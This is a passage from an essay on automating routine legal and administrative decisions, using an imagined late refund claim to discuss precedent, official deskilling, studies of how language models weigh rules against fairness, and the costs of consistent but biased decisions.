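Officials who see only exceptions may also lose their sense of what is exceptional. Suppose that software sends an official every late claim with a serious excuse. The official reads about Anna's five weeks, mostly spent in hospital, between claims involving an eviction and the death of a child. Next to those, her hospital stay may look like an ordinary inconvenience, although it would have stood out among claims from buyers who simply forgot.

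There is evidence on this from courts, though it does not involve AI. Adi Leibovitch, in *Punishing on a Curve* (2017), found that American judges sentenced the same offence more leniently when the rest of their caseload was more serious, and more harshly when it was milder. Judges evidently compare a case with the others they see. Sentencing differs from deciding whether to waive a deadline, but an official deciding whether hardship is "exceptional" faces a very similar comparison. If the effect is the same, people like Anna will find it harder to get an exception once officials no longer see the easy cases.

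The official also loses information. To judge whether a hospital stay explains a delay of 35 days, it helps to know how many other hospital patients claimed within the 30-day limit. No official read those claims, because software paid them. A table of the missing figures would help with this question, but the agency could supply one only if it had recorded hospital stays in claims that were on time.

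### Which disputes make the law

Courts in common-law countries develop rules through their published decisions. If software decides most disputes, judges will have fewer chances to develop them. Lord Pentland, Scotland's most senior judge, can imagine a future in which the vast majority of civil disputes bypass the traditional courts, according to LBC's *AI is 'entering the courtroom to stay'*.

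But courts have never seen a representative sample of disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, the two sides each estimate the claimant's chance of winning. They go to trial only if the claimant is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

*P*c − *P*d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

Here *P*c and *P*d are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates, *C* is the combined cost of a trial, *S* is the combined cost of settling and *J* is the sum at stake. If £10,000 is at stake and a trial costs the two sides £3,000 more than a settlement, they will go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points. If the extra cost exceeds the sum at stake, no difference is large enough for a trial, so a dispute over an £80 pushchair will rarely reach one.

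When a case is clearly strong or weak, both sides can see it and settle. The cases that reach judgment are mostly close ones, on which reasonable estimates differ. Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides have equal stakes, the share of trials claimants win will approach half as the parties' estimates become more accurate, almost regardless of what the law is. Later tests on American data found many types of case with win rates far from half, so the exact prediction is unreliable. The broader point, that settlement filters out the obvious cases, has held up much better.

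If software takes only cases that both sides would have settled, it removes hardly any judgments, which considerably weakens the worry about precedent. Most routine decisions also set no binding precedent, since rulings by the county court and first-level tribunals in the UK do not bind later courts.

The loss is more serious where software treats an unsettled question as routine. Many buyers besides Joe Burley may have lost disputes under eBay's rule that a matching ZIP code can prove delivery. A court could usefully decide whether that rule is fair, but eBay eventually refunded Burley, so he no longer had a reason to seek a ruling.

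Priest and Klein's model helps explain why an institution might do this. They noted that the results shift when one side has more at stake, for instance because a ruling will affect its later cases. If Anna threatens to sue, her £80 is all she can win, while the marketplace risks a ruling that lets every hospital patient claim late. The marketplace can pay her £80 and keep the rule. It could also do this before it had software, but software makes it easier to apply one untested rule to a million buyers and buy off the few who object.

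The cases that do get through can mislead in the other direction. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that judges tend to treat the dispute before them as typical of the cases their ruling will govern. A court that sees only Anna may create a generous exception for illness without considering the 990 of every thousand late claims that had no good excuse.

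Some areas need a steady supply of new human decisions even if the law is settled. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports that Vos sees damages for personal injury as an early candidate for machine decisions. The natural way to value a broken wrist is to look at past awards. If software makes all the new awards, it will eventually be copying its own earlier ones, and nobody will notice that public attitudes to, say, chronic pain have changed. This is an inference from how such awards work, and no court has yet automated enough of them to test it.

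### Why specialising may still be better

According to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026), Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, describes the aim as AI "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". She offered no evidence that this happens in practice, but there are good reasons to think it could.

If the imaginary agency keeps all ten officials, each hard case can have 130 minutes instead of 90. Bert Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) suggests that the extra time would matter. When a surge of immigration appeals reached two American federal appeals courts, their judges became less likely to overturn lower courts in unrelated civil cases, apparently because they were overloaded and looked less closely. Relieving officials of routine work should have the opposite effect, as long as the institution lets them keep the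 saved time for hard cases.

Officials who handle only hard cases also get more practice at them. Someone who decides 200 disputed disability claims a year will probably recognise a misleading medical report sooner than someone who decides 40 and spends the rest of the year on change-of-address forms. Hospitals send difficult operations to specialists for the same reason. But those specialists usually performed many simple operations first, so the argument applies better to today's experienced officials than to their replacements, who won't have started on simple cases.

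Removing the easy cases could make officials either more or less tired. A study of Israeli parole boards by Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session, then recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that the order of the cases was not random, which could explain much of the pattern. Even if tiredness does affect rulings, removing the easy cases might not help, because it spares an official dozens of repetitive files a day but leaves five 90-minute disputes in a row with no easier cases between them.

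A more basic objection is that lower skill may not matter if the software makes up for it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI than without it, so patients may be better off with a less skilled doctor and a working machine. The same could be true of routine claims. The argument is weaker for hard cases, because the software has handed those to a person.

### Giving people some ordinary cases back

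The most direct remedy is to send officials a random selection of routine cases. Bainbridge proposed something similar for plant operators, a short period of manual control in each shift. If the agency returns 5% of its routine cases, officials spend 67 hours a year on 400 of them, and the time saved falls from 31% to 29%. But only one in six of the cases officials see is then routine. To make it half, the agency has to return 2,000 routine cases, and the saving falls to 23%. No one has established how many routine cases an official needs to see, so a sensible agency would start with a few hundred and test whether its officials' decisions improve.

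Officials should decide these cases before they see the software's answer, because otherwise they only practise agreeing with it. The same cases can then serve as the random audit of automated decisions, so the agency doesn't have to pay for a separate one. Comparing the two answers afterwards gives officials the feedback that Bainbridge thought people learn from. The drawback is that the 400 people selected wait longer for a decision. In a benefit claim, the agency can avoid most of this delay by paying what the software awards and topping it up later if the official awards more. In a dispute between a buyer and a seller, one of them has to wait or risk having the result reversed.

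New officials need more than this. An agency could have them spend their first six months on ordinary cases without AI, as Sales proposes for parts of legal training. If the agency hires one person a year at a cost of £40,000, this would cost up to £20,000 a year, less the value of the cases the trainee decides. Training on old files with the results removed costs less and lets an instructor compare trainees on the same facts, but it doesn't teach them to telephone a claimant and ask about anything missing from the form.

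None of this produces precedent. An institution has to send some ordinary disputes to a court or tribunal that can give public reasons and bind later decision-makers. Tribunals in the UK can already choose a lead case to resolve a question that many claims share. But Anna will not spend a year litigating over £80, particularly if the marketplace offers her the money in the first week. The institution or a public body would have to keep the case going by paying for both sides' lawyers and asking for a ruling even after she has her refund.

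## How language models decide when the rule and fairness point different ways

Suppose the marketplace adds a box to its form, and Anna writes in it that she spent most of the five weeks in hospital. A language model reads her answer, which gives the software the fact that distinguishes her case from Ben's. But the rule gives buyers 30 days and doesn't mention hospitals, so her £80 depends on what the model does with a fact that matters to fairness but not to the wording of the rule.

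Several research groups have tested language models on conflicts between rules and fairness, and their results seem contradictory. Some found that models apply the law and ignore everything else. Others found that models interpret rules according to their purpose, much as people do, or that they sentence offenders much as courts did.

### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, a simulated appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The file came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed the original experiment, varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. A judge who simply follows the law should respond to the precedent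 and ignore how sympathetic the defendant seems.

GPT-4o did exactly that, and the judges did roughly the opposite. Law students in the original research had decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* reports that they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The article, which an AI model drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes this to GPT-4o's "architecture". That claim goes too far, because they varied only the instructions, and a model with the same architecture but different training might decide differently.

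They count the result against GPT-4o. Judge Cynthia Norton, who sits in a US bankruptcy court, quotes their reasoning that unless students are better judges than professionals, "GPT is a worse judge than the professionals". But experience might teach judges when to depart from a rule, or it might make them more confident in their prejudices. The sympathy in this experiment concerned the defendant's character, and few people would think it fair for someone accused of war crimes to do better on appeal because he seemed likeable. Anna's hospital stay is different because it explains why she missed the deadline.

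The comparison also relies on only 31 judges, about eight for each of the four versions. If judges were otherwise evenly split, chance could hide a difference of up to about 35 percentage points between those with precedent on one side and those with it on the other. According to a summary that Bownds (2017) reproduces in *Decision-making*, precedent had no detectable effect "when weak". Judges may properly give a weak precedent little weight, so GPT-4o's strong response to it was not necessarily the better legal judgment.

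### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested newer models on a more mundane case, again borrowed from an experiment on judges. For that experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a fictional car accident claim. The judges had to work out which state's law applied, and this affected how much the injured person could recover in damages.

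Klerman and Spamann describe eight versions of the experiment. The court was in either Wyoming or South Dakota, the facts pointed to either Kansas or Nebraska law, and either the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Wyoming uses a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which gives judges more discretion.

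Accounts of *Silicon Formalism* report that GPT-5 scored 100% for legally correct decisions and the judges scored 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied the standard as reliably as the rule. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

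Some of the 48% of decisions that departed from the law may reflect a steady preference for compensating injured people rather than guessing. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If the law required a cap in half of the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be correct half the time, close to the 52% observed. Posner and Saran accept that a departure from the law, as they define it, can be a legitimate use of discretion, particularly under a standard.

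Klerman and Spamann also found no evidence that sympathy affected these judges. The popular account of this research, that sympathy sways judges while models follow the law, therefore fits the war-crimes appeal but not the car accident. The models behaved similarly in both experiments, but the judges' behaviour differed between them.

The perfect score comes from a few versions of one legal problem. The federal judges worked alone under time pressure, without the law clerks who normally research such questions for them. Klerman and Spamann had published their work years before GPT-5 came out, so the model's training data may have included a discussion of the problem. The result is still good evidence that recent models can apply a technical legal test without error, which many routine decisions require. It is weaker evidence about what they do when the correct legal answer is unfair, because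 neither state's law was obviously unjust to anybody.

### Told to follow the law, or told to do justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested how language models decide cases in which the rule and fairness conflict. Their six experiments used short written cases to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and produced about 50,000 decisions.

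People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, but the language models Katz and Zamir tested did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

Neither instruction would give the marketplace what it wants. If the model is told to "apply the rules", Anna gets nothing. If it is told to "do what is just", she probably gets the £80, but Ben's claim for his pushchair was also eleven days late, and the deadline is the only reason to refuse him. If the model disregards the deadline, both of them win, as does a buyer who waits until the following spring to claim, and the seller loses whatever protection the 30 days offered.

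Katz and Zamir also tested techniques that change how people decide. Requiring reasons and supplying precedents had little effect on the models. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. The same two techniques had failed with GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. When instructed to follow the law, the models left justice out of both their decisions and their written reasons, so anyone who read only the reasons in Anna's case would probably not learn that there was a fairness problem.

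This is the strongest evidence that language models handle the conflict badly, because it covers three companies' models and compares them with working lawyers. It is narrower than the number of decisions suggests. The experiments averaged more than 8,000 decisions each, which makes the results precise for the particular stories used, but they are much weaker evidence about other stories.

There is also a reasonable defence of the models. If an institution tells an official to follow the law and the official quietly makes an exception, we could say the official failed to do the job. People can get away with such exceptions because they understand "follow the law" to allow some leeway. How much leeway is rarely written down, and the models applied the instruction literally.

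Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes a related experiment on contracts, where that defence works less well. When the other side to a contract faced genuine hardship, people sometimes gave up a right or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legal. Here the model was doing more than obeying a narrow instruction about the law. This result is discouraging for a marketplace that hoped its software would nudge sellers towards a compromise with Anna.

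### Reading a rule for its purpose

GPT-4o's results are quite different in the experiments by Nunes and colleagues, which include the story about the restaurant with the dog ban. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models read stories like that one and rated how much they agreed that the person in the story "broke the rule".

Nunes and colleagues wanted to know whether models understand rules or have only memorised published examples, so some participants read stories that had been online for years and others read matching new stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. Each model answered in 240 separate runs.

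Both the text and the purpose of a rule affected every model's ratings. In the published stories, a breach of the text raised people's agreement by about 3.1 points on the rating scale, and the models' by 3.1 to 4.2. In the new stories, it raised people's agreement by 2.8 points and the models' by 2.6 to 3.5. Nobody had predicted that the text would matter a little less in the new stories, but it did for people and for all four models. Memorised answers could hardly have produced this shared drop. A breach of purpose raised the models' agreement in the new stories by 2.4 to 3.2 points, nearly as much as a breach of the text.

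This pattern held across all five experiments, with 13 models, when the models' instructions and the numbers on the scale were changed. Giving models more time to reason made no detectable difference in most cases, although Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, gave purpose more weight at higher reasoning settings. An institution can't assume that paying for longer reasoning will make decisions more flexible.

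Nunes and colleagues discarded 992 of GPT-4o's 3,840 answers, about a quarter, because the model failed an attention-check question. This would worry anyone who wanted to use GPT-4o for real cases, because a benefits agency would have sent those answers out as decisions.

The question in these experiments is also narrower than the one an official faces. Many people would say that Louis broke the rule by bringing his service dog but that the restaurant should not turn him away. Even a model that perfectly understood the purpose of the 30-day deadline could refuse Anna. The deadline exists partly so that sellers know when they can stop worrying about a sale, and an exception for hospital patients would make that less certain.

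### Sentencing in 128 criminal cases

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real adjudication by using 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, each with publicly released recordings or footage. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One gives the court's actual decision, a "rigid" one applies the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and an "ungrounded" one argues from the story of the case on legal grounds that the record doesn't support.

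Each model received the evidence, the background, candidate statutes and comparable precedents, and then chose a charge, an outcome and a sentence. Tu and colleagues measured how far this was from each of the three written judgments:

ρ = *λ*d × (1 if the type of outcome differs, otherwise 0) + *λ*s × |log(1 + *s*) − log(1 + *s*′)| / log(1 + *s*max)

Here *s* and *s*′ are the two sentences, *s*max is the longest sentence in the data, and the two *λ*s set how much each part counts. The logarithms make the difference between six months and a year count nearly as much as the difference between five years and ten. The model's judgment is classed with whichever of the three is nearest.

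Tu and colleagues tested the models on 128 of the cases. Converted from percentages into numbers of cases, the results were:

| Model | Nearest the court's judgment | Nearest the rigid one | Nearest the ungrounded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
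| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

GPT-5.6 landed nearest the court's judgment in 93.75% of cases, and seven of its eight misses were rigid. Tu and colleagues conclude that commercial models tend to fail by falling back on the statute, while the last three models in the table, which anyone can download, tend to fail by inventing grounds. This describes the misses correctly, but on these figures the better models are not more rigid. The commercial models produced between 7 and 15 rigid judgments each, and the others between 15 and 26. Rigid judgments make up a larger share of the commercial models' misses because those models invented grounds much less often. Eight misses are also very few to draw a conclusion from, and Gemini's split of seven rigid misses to five with invented grounds could easily be chance.

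"Nearest" is a lenient test because an answer can pass without being exact. GPT-5.6 gave the exact charge in 89% of cases and the exact sentence in 85%, so some defendants whose cases count as successes would have served a different term.

Tu and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen, one of the weaker models, without retraining it. Their system establishes each element of the offence separately, then gives the model notes on how courts have treated comparable circumstances. With this help, Qwen came nearest to the court's judgment in 109 cases, up from 70. When they removed the notes, its misses shifted towards rigid judgments. A rival system that had Qwen search the legal materials cut its ungrounded judgments from 39 to 2, but its rigid ones rose from 19 to 23. That rise is too small to rely on, but it makes sense that giving a model more law would stop it from inventing law without making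 it less rigid. A marketplace that wants its software to make sensible exceptions should probably show it the exceptions its staff have made, with their reasons.

The results are weaker evidence about conflicts between law and fairness than the word "rigid" suggests. Criminal courts can usually choose from a range of sentences and are legally expected to consider the circumstances, whereas the rule in Anna's case leaves no room for discretion. A criminal court that ignores the circumstances makes a legal mistake as well as an unfair decision.

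### How much a better advocate matters

In a real dispute, the parties also write to the model. Anna's chatbot might write two moving pages about her illness, and the seller's might write a short, clear explanation of why deadlines matter.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examine how far the quality of advocacy affects a model's decision. Judges must be open to persuasion to give the parties a real hearing, but if they always side with the better advocate, the parties' resources settle the case. To distinguish openness to argument from deference to the better advocate, Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Models of varying ability wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided each case after reading the facts and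 both sides' arguments.

When one side swaps a weak advocate for a strong one, the facts and the law stay the same, so any change in the decision comes from the advocacy. Suppose a claimant wins 40 runs out of 100 with a weak advocate and 70 with a strong one. Better writing or legal research has raised the claimant's win rate by 30 percentage points.

Suttle and Lillis report that how persuadable models appear changes when two advocates compete instead of one arguing alone. Most earlier research used a single advocate and found that larger models and those that reason at length are harder to persuade. A court shouldn't assume that this finding holds when two sides argue.

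They also separate the legal content of an argument from its style, which matters for fairness. If the models respond mainly to content, a free chatbot might help Anna by finding an exception she had never heard of. But if they respond mainly to style, the advantage goes to whoever has the better chatbot, which in most consumer disputes will be the business.

Their 15 questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether persuasion made the decisions better or worse. The questions are also far harder than the case of the late pushchair. On an easy question, a competent decision-maker should reach the same answer no matter who argues it.

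### Why one model can look both rigid and flexible

GPT-4o was a strict formalist in the war-crimes appeal and in Katz and Zamir's experiments, but it gave weight to a rule's purpose in Nunes and colleagues' experiments. Older models being more rigid than newer ones can't explain this difference, because the model was the same.

A better explanation is that the experiments set different considerations against the text of the rule. Lawyers treat a rule's purpose as part of the law, and judges often discuss it in their opinions. Judges also discuss the circumstances of an offence when they pass sentence, but whether the defendant is likeable is officially irrelevant. The results fit together fairly well if models use the considerations that the law recognises and discard the rest, as GPT-4o did when it called the sympathetic facts legally irrelevant.

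Posner suggests why training would have this effect. According to the University of Chicago Law School's report of his lecture, he said that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to whatever else moved the judge. Law students learn from the same opinions, which might be why their decisions resembled GPT-4o's. A proper test of this hypothesis would give one model several versions of the same case, with the fairness argument sometimes inside the law and sometimes outside it, which none of these studies did.

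If the hypothesis is right, the simplest remedy is to change the rule instead of the model. The marketplace could add that "the 30 days do not include time when serious illness prevented the buyer from claiming". Anna's stay in hospital would then be legally relevant, and even a strict formalist would have to consider it. This rule covers only illness, so to allow for other good excuses, the marketplace could adopt a standard that extends the deadline for "any good reason outside the buyer's control". GPT-5's performance under South Dakota law is mildly encouraging evidence that models can apply standards, though "good reason" leaves much more open than the question of which state's law governs a car accident.

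The instructions also matter. Katz and Zamir's results suggest a way to use the models' tendency to answer only the question they are asked. The marketplace could ask, in separate runs, whether the rule allows the claim and whether it would be unfair to hold this buyer to the deadline. Ben gets a no to both questions, so the software refuses his claim. Anna gets a no to the first and a yes to the second, so her claim goes to a person. The wording of the second question matters because a general question about justice would also favour Ben, whose pushchair was late too.

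This would cost more than it first seems. Take the same 1,000 late claims, ten of them with a good reason, and suppose that 200 of the buyers write something that changes the model's answer. At £40 a review, the marketplace spends £8,000 to find ten people, or £800 for each £80 refund. If asking first for a document, such as a hospital discharge letter, cuts the 200 to 20, the cost falls to £80 for each person found. For a benefit that pays somebody's rent, even £800 could be worth spending. Researchers would need to test the method before anyone adopted it, since the models might answer the second question badly.

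Researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct decision. *Silicon Formalism* measures everyone against the law, and the judges do badly. *JusticeAxis* treats what the courts did as the right answer, so judges are correct by definition. Nunes and colleagues compare models with members of the public. If most officials would waive the deadline for Anna, a model that refuses her is right when measured against the law and wrong when measured against what officials do.

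Another measure compares a model's sentences with the average sentence given by a group of judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses this measure and finds that every model was closer to the average than the judges were. If three judges give the same offender 12, 24 and 36 months, a model that says 24 matches the average exactly, while the judges are on average eight months away from it. But the judge who said 12 may have noticed something the others missed, and under this measure that judge's difference from the average still counts as an error.

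The age of the models may still matter somewhat. Katz and Zamir tested models from 2024 and 2025, while Tu and colleagues tested much newer ones. Researchers should rerun Katz and Zamir's cases on 2026 models, because institutions buying software now will not be buying GPT-4o.

### A claim with half the facts missing

In all of these experiments, the researchers decide which facts the model sees, state them clearly and make sure they are true. Tu and colleagues went furthest, expanding each case into a single document with its background and the relevant law. By contrast, Anna's file might say "sorry its late, was in hosp", with no dates or proof.

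A person who read that could telephone her. A model would have to identify that it needs to find out when she went in and came out, ask her, and judge whether her answer is true, since Ben could type the same words. None of the experiments tests whether models ask for missing facts or how they treat an excuse that may be false. None uses live, low-value disputes or compares models with the officials who decide such claims every day.

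Good answers to short questions also don't guarantee a good written decision. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on Poland's exam for members of its public procurement appeals chamber. The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice section, but none passed the section that required a written judgment. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are both now old, so newer models may well do better.

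An institution can test its own system without waiting for researchers. It could take 50 old claims that missed the deadline and run each one twice, once unchanged and once with an added sentence about a stay in hospital. This repeats the war-crimes experiment on a small scale, but with a fact that ought to matter. If the decision never changes in 50 pairs, the institution can be 95% confident that such a sentence changes fewer than about 6% of decisions. It could then repeat the test with the sentence misspelt, without dates, or in the middle of a complaint about the courier, since claimants are likely to write that way.

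## What consistency is worth, and when it becomes unfair

Suppose the marketplace runs this test and the model refuses the late claim in all 50 pairs, whether or not the claimant was in the hospital. The model is consistent, but whether that is good depends on why people want consistent decisions. Their reasons are stronger than they would seem to Anna in the hospital.

### The case for refusing Anna

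Most people's first argument for consistency is equal treatment. If one official forgives Anna and another refuses the next hospital patient, the second patient has a grievance, even though the rule allowed the refusal. But no two claims are alike in every respect, and an official can't work out from equality alone which differences matter. Schauer (1988) argues in *Formalism* that there is nothing essentially just about deciding by rules, because a rule can exclude a fact that a just decision depends on.

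Predictability is a stronger reason for applying rules consistently. If officials sometimes accept late claims, no seller can be sure that a sale is final once the deadline has passed, even if the buyer never complains.

Fixed rules can also save work. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, finds that rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to follow and apply. If a marketplace spends £20,000 working out a detailed rule on late claims, it might then pay £5 to apply it to each case, compared with £40 for an official to decide whether a delay was "reasonable". The rule is cheaper overall from the 572nd case, which a large platform might reach within a morning. A language model that applies the standard for pennies removes most of this saving, but sellers still have to guess whether the model will classify a delay as reasonable.

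The argument from prejudice is harder for Anna's supporters to answer. When a legal system gives a judge both a rule and a way round it, something else has to determine which one the judge uses. Schauer's list of possible influences includes the judge's own views about deadlines and the "moral, political, or physical attractiveness of the parties". An official may believe Anna because she writes as the official's friends do, and disbelieve another patient who writes badly or has a foreign name. Looks, class and race can affect an official's sympathy without the official noticing. A deadline protects the second patient from this prejudice, but only by refusing both patients.

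People also want judges to ignore emotionally moving facts more often than they admit. Courts are supposed to disregard how repulsive a speaker's opinions are when deciding whether he may speak, and how guilty a defendant looks when deciding whether the police searched his house lawfully. An injured person's wealth shouldn't affect whether a careless driver pays the hospital bill. Schauer describes this attitude as modesty, and the official who refuses Anna can claim the same modesty.

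Consistency also limits how good decisions can be. Schauer writes, "Rules doom decisionmaking to mediocrity by mandating the inaccessibility of excellence." An official bound by a rule can never do better than a perfect official who is free of it. Accepting that limit makes sense when an institution can't tell its wise officials from its prejudiced ones, because then it has to bind both. In a later article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer calls the arguments from certainty and predictability "frequently overstated" and relies mainly on the idea that rules allocate power. The 30-day limit, for example, gives the decision about hospital patients to whoever wrote the marketplace's terms instead of the official on duty.

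### Aristotle's lead ruler

In book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how equity can be good if it departs from what the law requires. Laws have to be written in general terms, he answers, but on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. The lawmaker therefore provides for the usual case, knowing that there will be exceptions. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker, because human affairs are too varied for anyone to do better. When an exception arises, he says, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. He compares this with the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

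This permits less than the instruction to "do what is just", which led models to disregard the legal rules in Katz and Zamir's experiments. For Anna, the question is whether the marketplace overlooked hospital patients when it chose 30 days. If it did, refusing her repeats the oversight. If it considered them and decided that sellers' peace of mind mattered more, an official who pays her is overruling the marketplace, which Aristotle's argument doesn't support. Marketplace staff can ask the colleagues who set the deadline, whereas judges usually have to guess what a long-dead legislature intended.

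Aristotle also applies equity to the parties, which modern discussions tend to leave out. He says an equitable person accepts less than the law allows him. A process in which the seller learns about the hospital before anyone rules on the deadline gives him the chance to simply refund Anna.

Eric Posner raised a different objection to strictness in his 2026 lecture. He noted that law students share AI's rigidity and asked, according to the University of Chicago Law School, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The question is effective because nearly everyone would say no. But they might say no because students have never assessed a lying witness or managed a courtroom, and that inexperience has little to do with formalism. A conscientious law student might handle a queue of £80 refund claims rather well.

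Posner also said that in a case that could go either way, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". A human's coin flip is no more accurate than a machine's, so his point seems to be that people can argue with a judge and hold the judge responsible. That is a reason to have human judges even in cases where they decide no better than software.

The law may also improve through exceptions. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that one aim of modern law is to improve people's moral perception, roughly their ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, and that AI threatens this aim. On this view, an official who reads about Anna's hospital stay might see for the first time that the deadline is hard on anyone who falls ill, and the marketplace might then change the deadline. Van Grunsven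 is mostly pessimistic but speculates that AI could sometimes help. For instance, it could search a year's refusals for the word "hospital", which no official has time to do.

### Getting used to the machine's kind of justice

Legal systems mix strict rules with exceptions, and automation may change the balance between them. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) distinguishes the two approaches to justice in this mix. **Codified justice** puts standardisation above discretion, as when an agency uses a grid to decide a disability award. **Equitable justice** relies on a judge's discretionary moral judgment, and people often expect it most in criminal cases and appeals.

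Re and Solow-Niederman mainly argue that automation changes whether people value codified justice or case-by-case judgment more. Institutions buy software because it delivers codified justice cheaply and at least looks impartial. People then come to expect quick, uniform answers, and an official who makes an exception starts to look as if she is doing someone a favour. That makes the next purchase of software easier to defend. Re and Solow-Niederman also expect the legal system to become harder to understand and more alienating, which could leave people disillusioned with it.

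Jotwell's *Oyez! Robot*, a review of their article, gives an example from football. Video now generally settles whether the ball crossed the line, but the human referee keeps the final say on penalties and sendings-off. Fans have long expected referees to use that discretion to produce a fair result as well as a technically correct one. Video could tilt these decisions towards technical correctness too, though according to the review it's too soon to know.

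The claim about values is a prediction made in 2019, before language models could discuss Anna's illness as easily as ignore it. Equitable justice was expensive then because it needed a person. Software can now produce text that reads like equitable justice. Anna might receive a warm paragraph about her recovery, followed by the same refusal that Ben gets. If people come to accept such letters as individual consideration, their values will have changed without anyone choosing codified justice.

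Re and Solow-Niederman discuss several responses, including coding equity into the software and dividing the work between machines and people. They think the most promising response is for government to play a larger part in the market for these systems. This makes sense because vendors compete on what their customers can measure, and customers can measure consistency much more easily than fairness.

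### Underpaying everybody by £200

Statisticians distinguish two ways in which a set of decisions can be wrong. Bias is the gap between the average decision and the right one. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in cases that are alike. Each award misses the right figure by the bias plus that award's own distance from the average. If a statistician squares all the misses and averages them, the cross terms disappear, because the distances above and below the average cancel out. What remains is

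mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where the standard deviation of the awards measures the noise. Take a group of identical claims for which the right award is £1,000:

| Who decides | Average award | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | £1,000 | £300 | 90,000 |
| A machine | £800 | £20 | 40,400 |
| Three officials, averaged | £1,000 | £173 | 30,000 |
| The machine, plus £200 | £1,000 | £20 | 400 |

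The machine's error is less than half the single official's. But it underpays nearly everyone by about £200, so 10,000 claimants together lose £2 million. By this measure, the agency should prefer the machine to a single official even if it underpaid everyone by £299.

Mean squared error treats overpayments and underpayments of the same size as equally bad, but claimants don't. If the officials' awards follow a bell curve, the half of the 10,000 claimants who are underpaid lose about £1.2 million in total, and the overpaid half gain the same amount. Three-quarters of claimants would get more from an official than from the machine. But about one in 40 would get less than £412 from an official, whereas the machine hardly ever pays less than £740. A claimant with rent to pay might therefore reasonably choose the machine.

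The agency has options besides these two. It could add £200 to each of the machine's awards, which would leave almost no error. It could also have three officials decide each claim independently and average their awards, which would be more accurate than the uncorrected machine, at three times the staff cost.

However, nobody can correct the £200 error without knowing about it. The agency can measure noise by giving the same file to ten officials and comparing their answers, even if it doesn't know the right one. It can measure bias only if it knows the right award, or at least has a better estimate than its officials' habits provide. An agency that tracks only noise will see its figures improve sharply when the machine is introduced, even if the bias remains.

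Claimants also find consistent errors harder to notice. Someone who receives £700 and learns that a neighbour got £1,200 has an obvious reason to appeal. If both wrongly receive about £800, comparing their payments won't reveal the mistake. In the Netherlands, a harsh reading of the childcare benefit rules hurt thousands of families, partly because officials applied it so uniformly.

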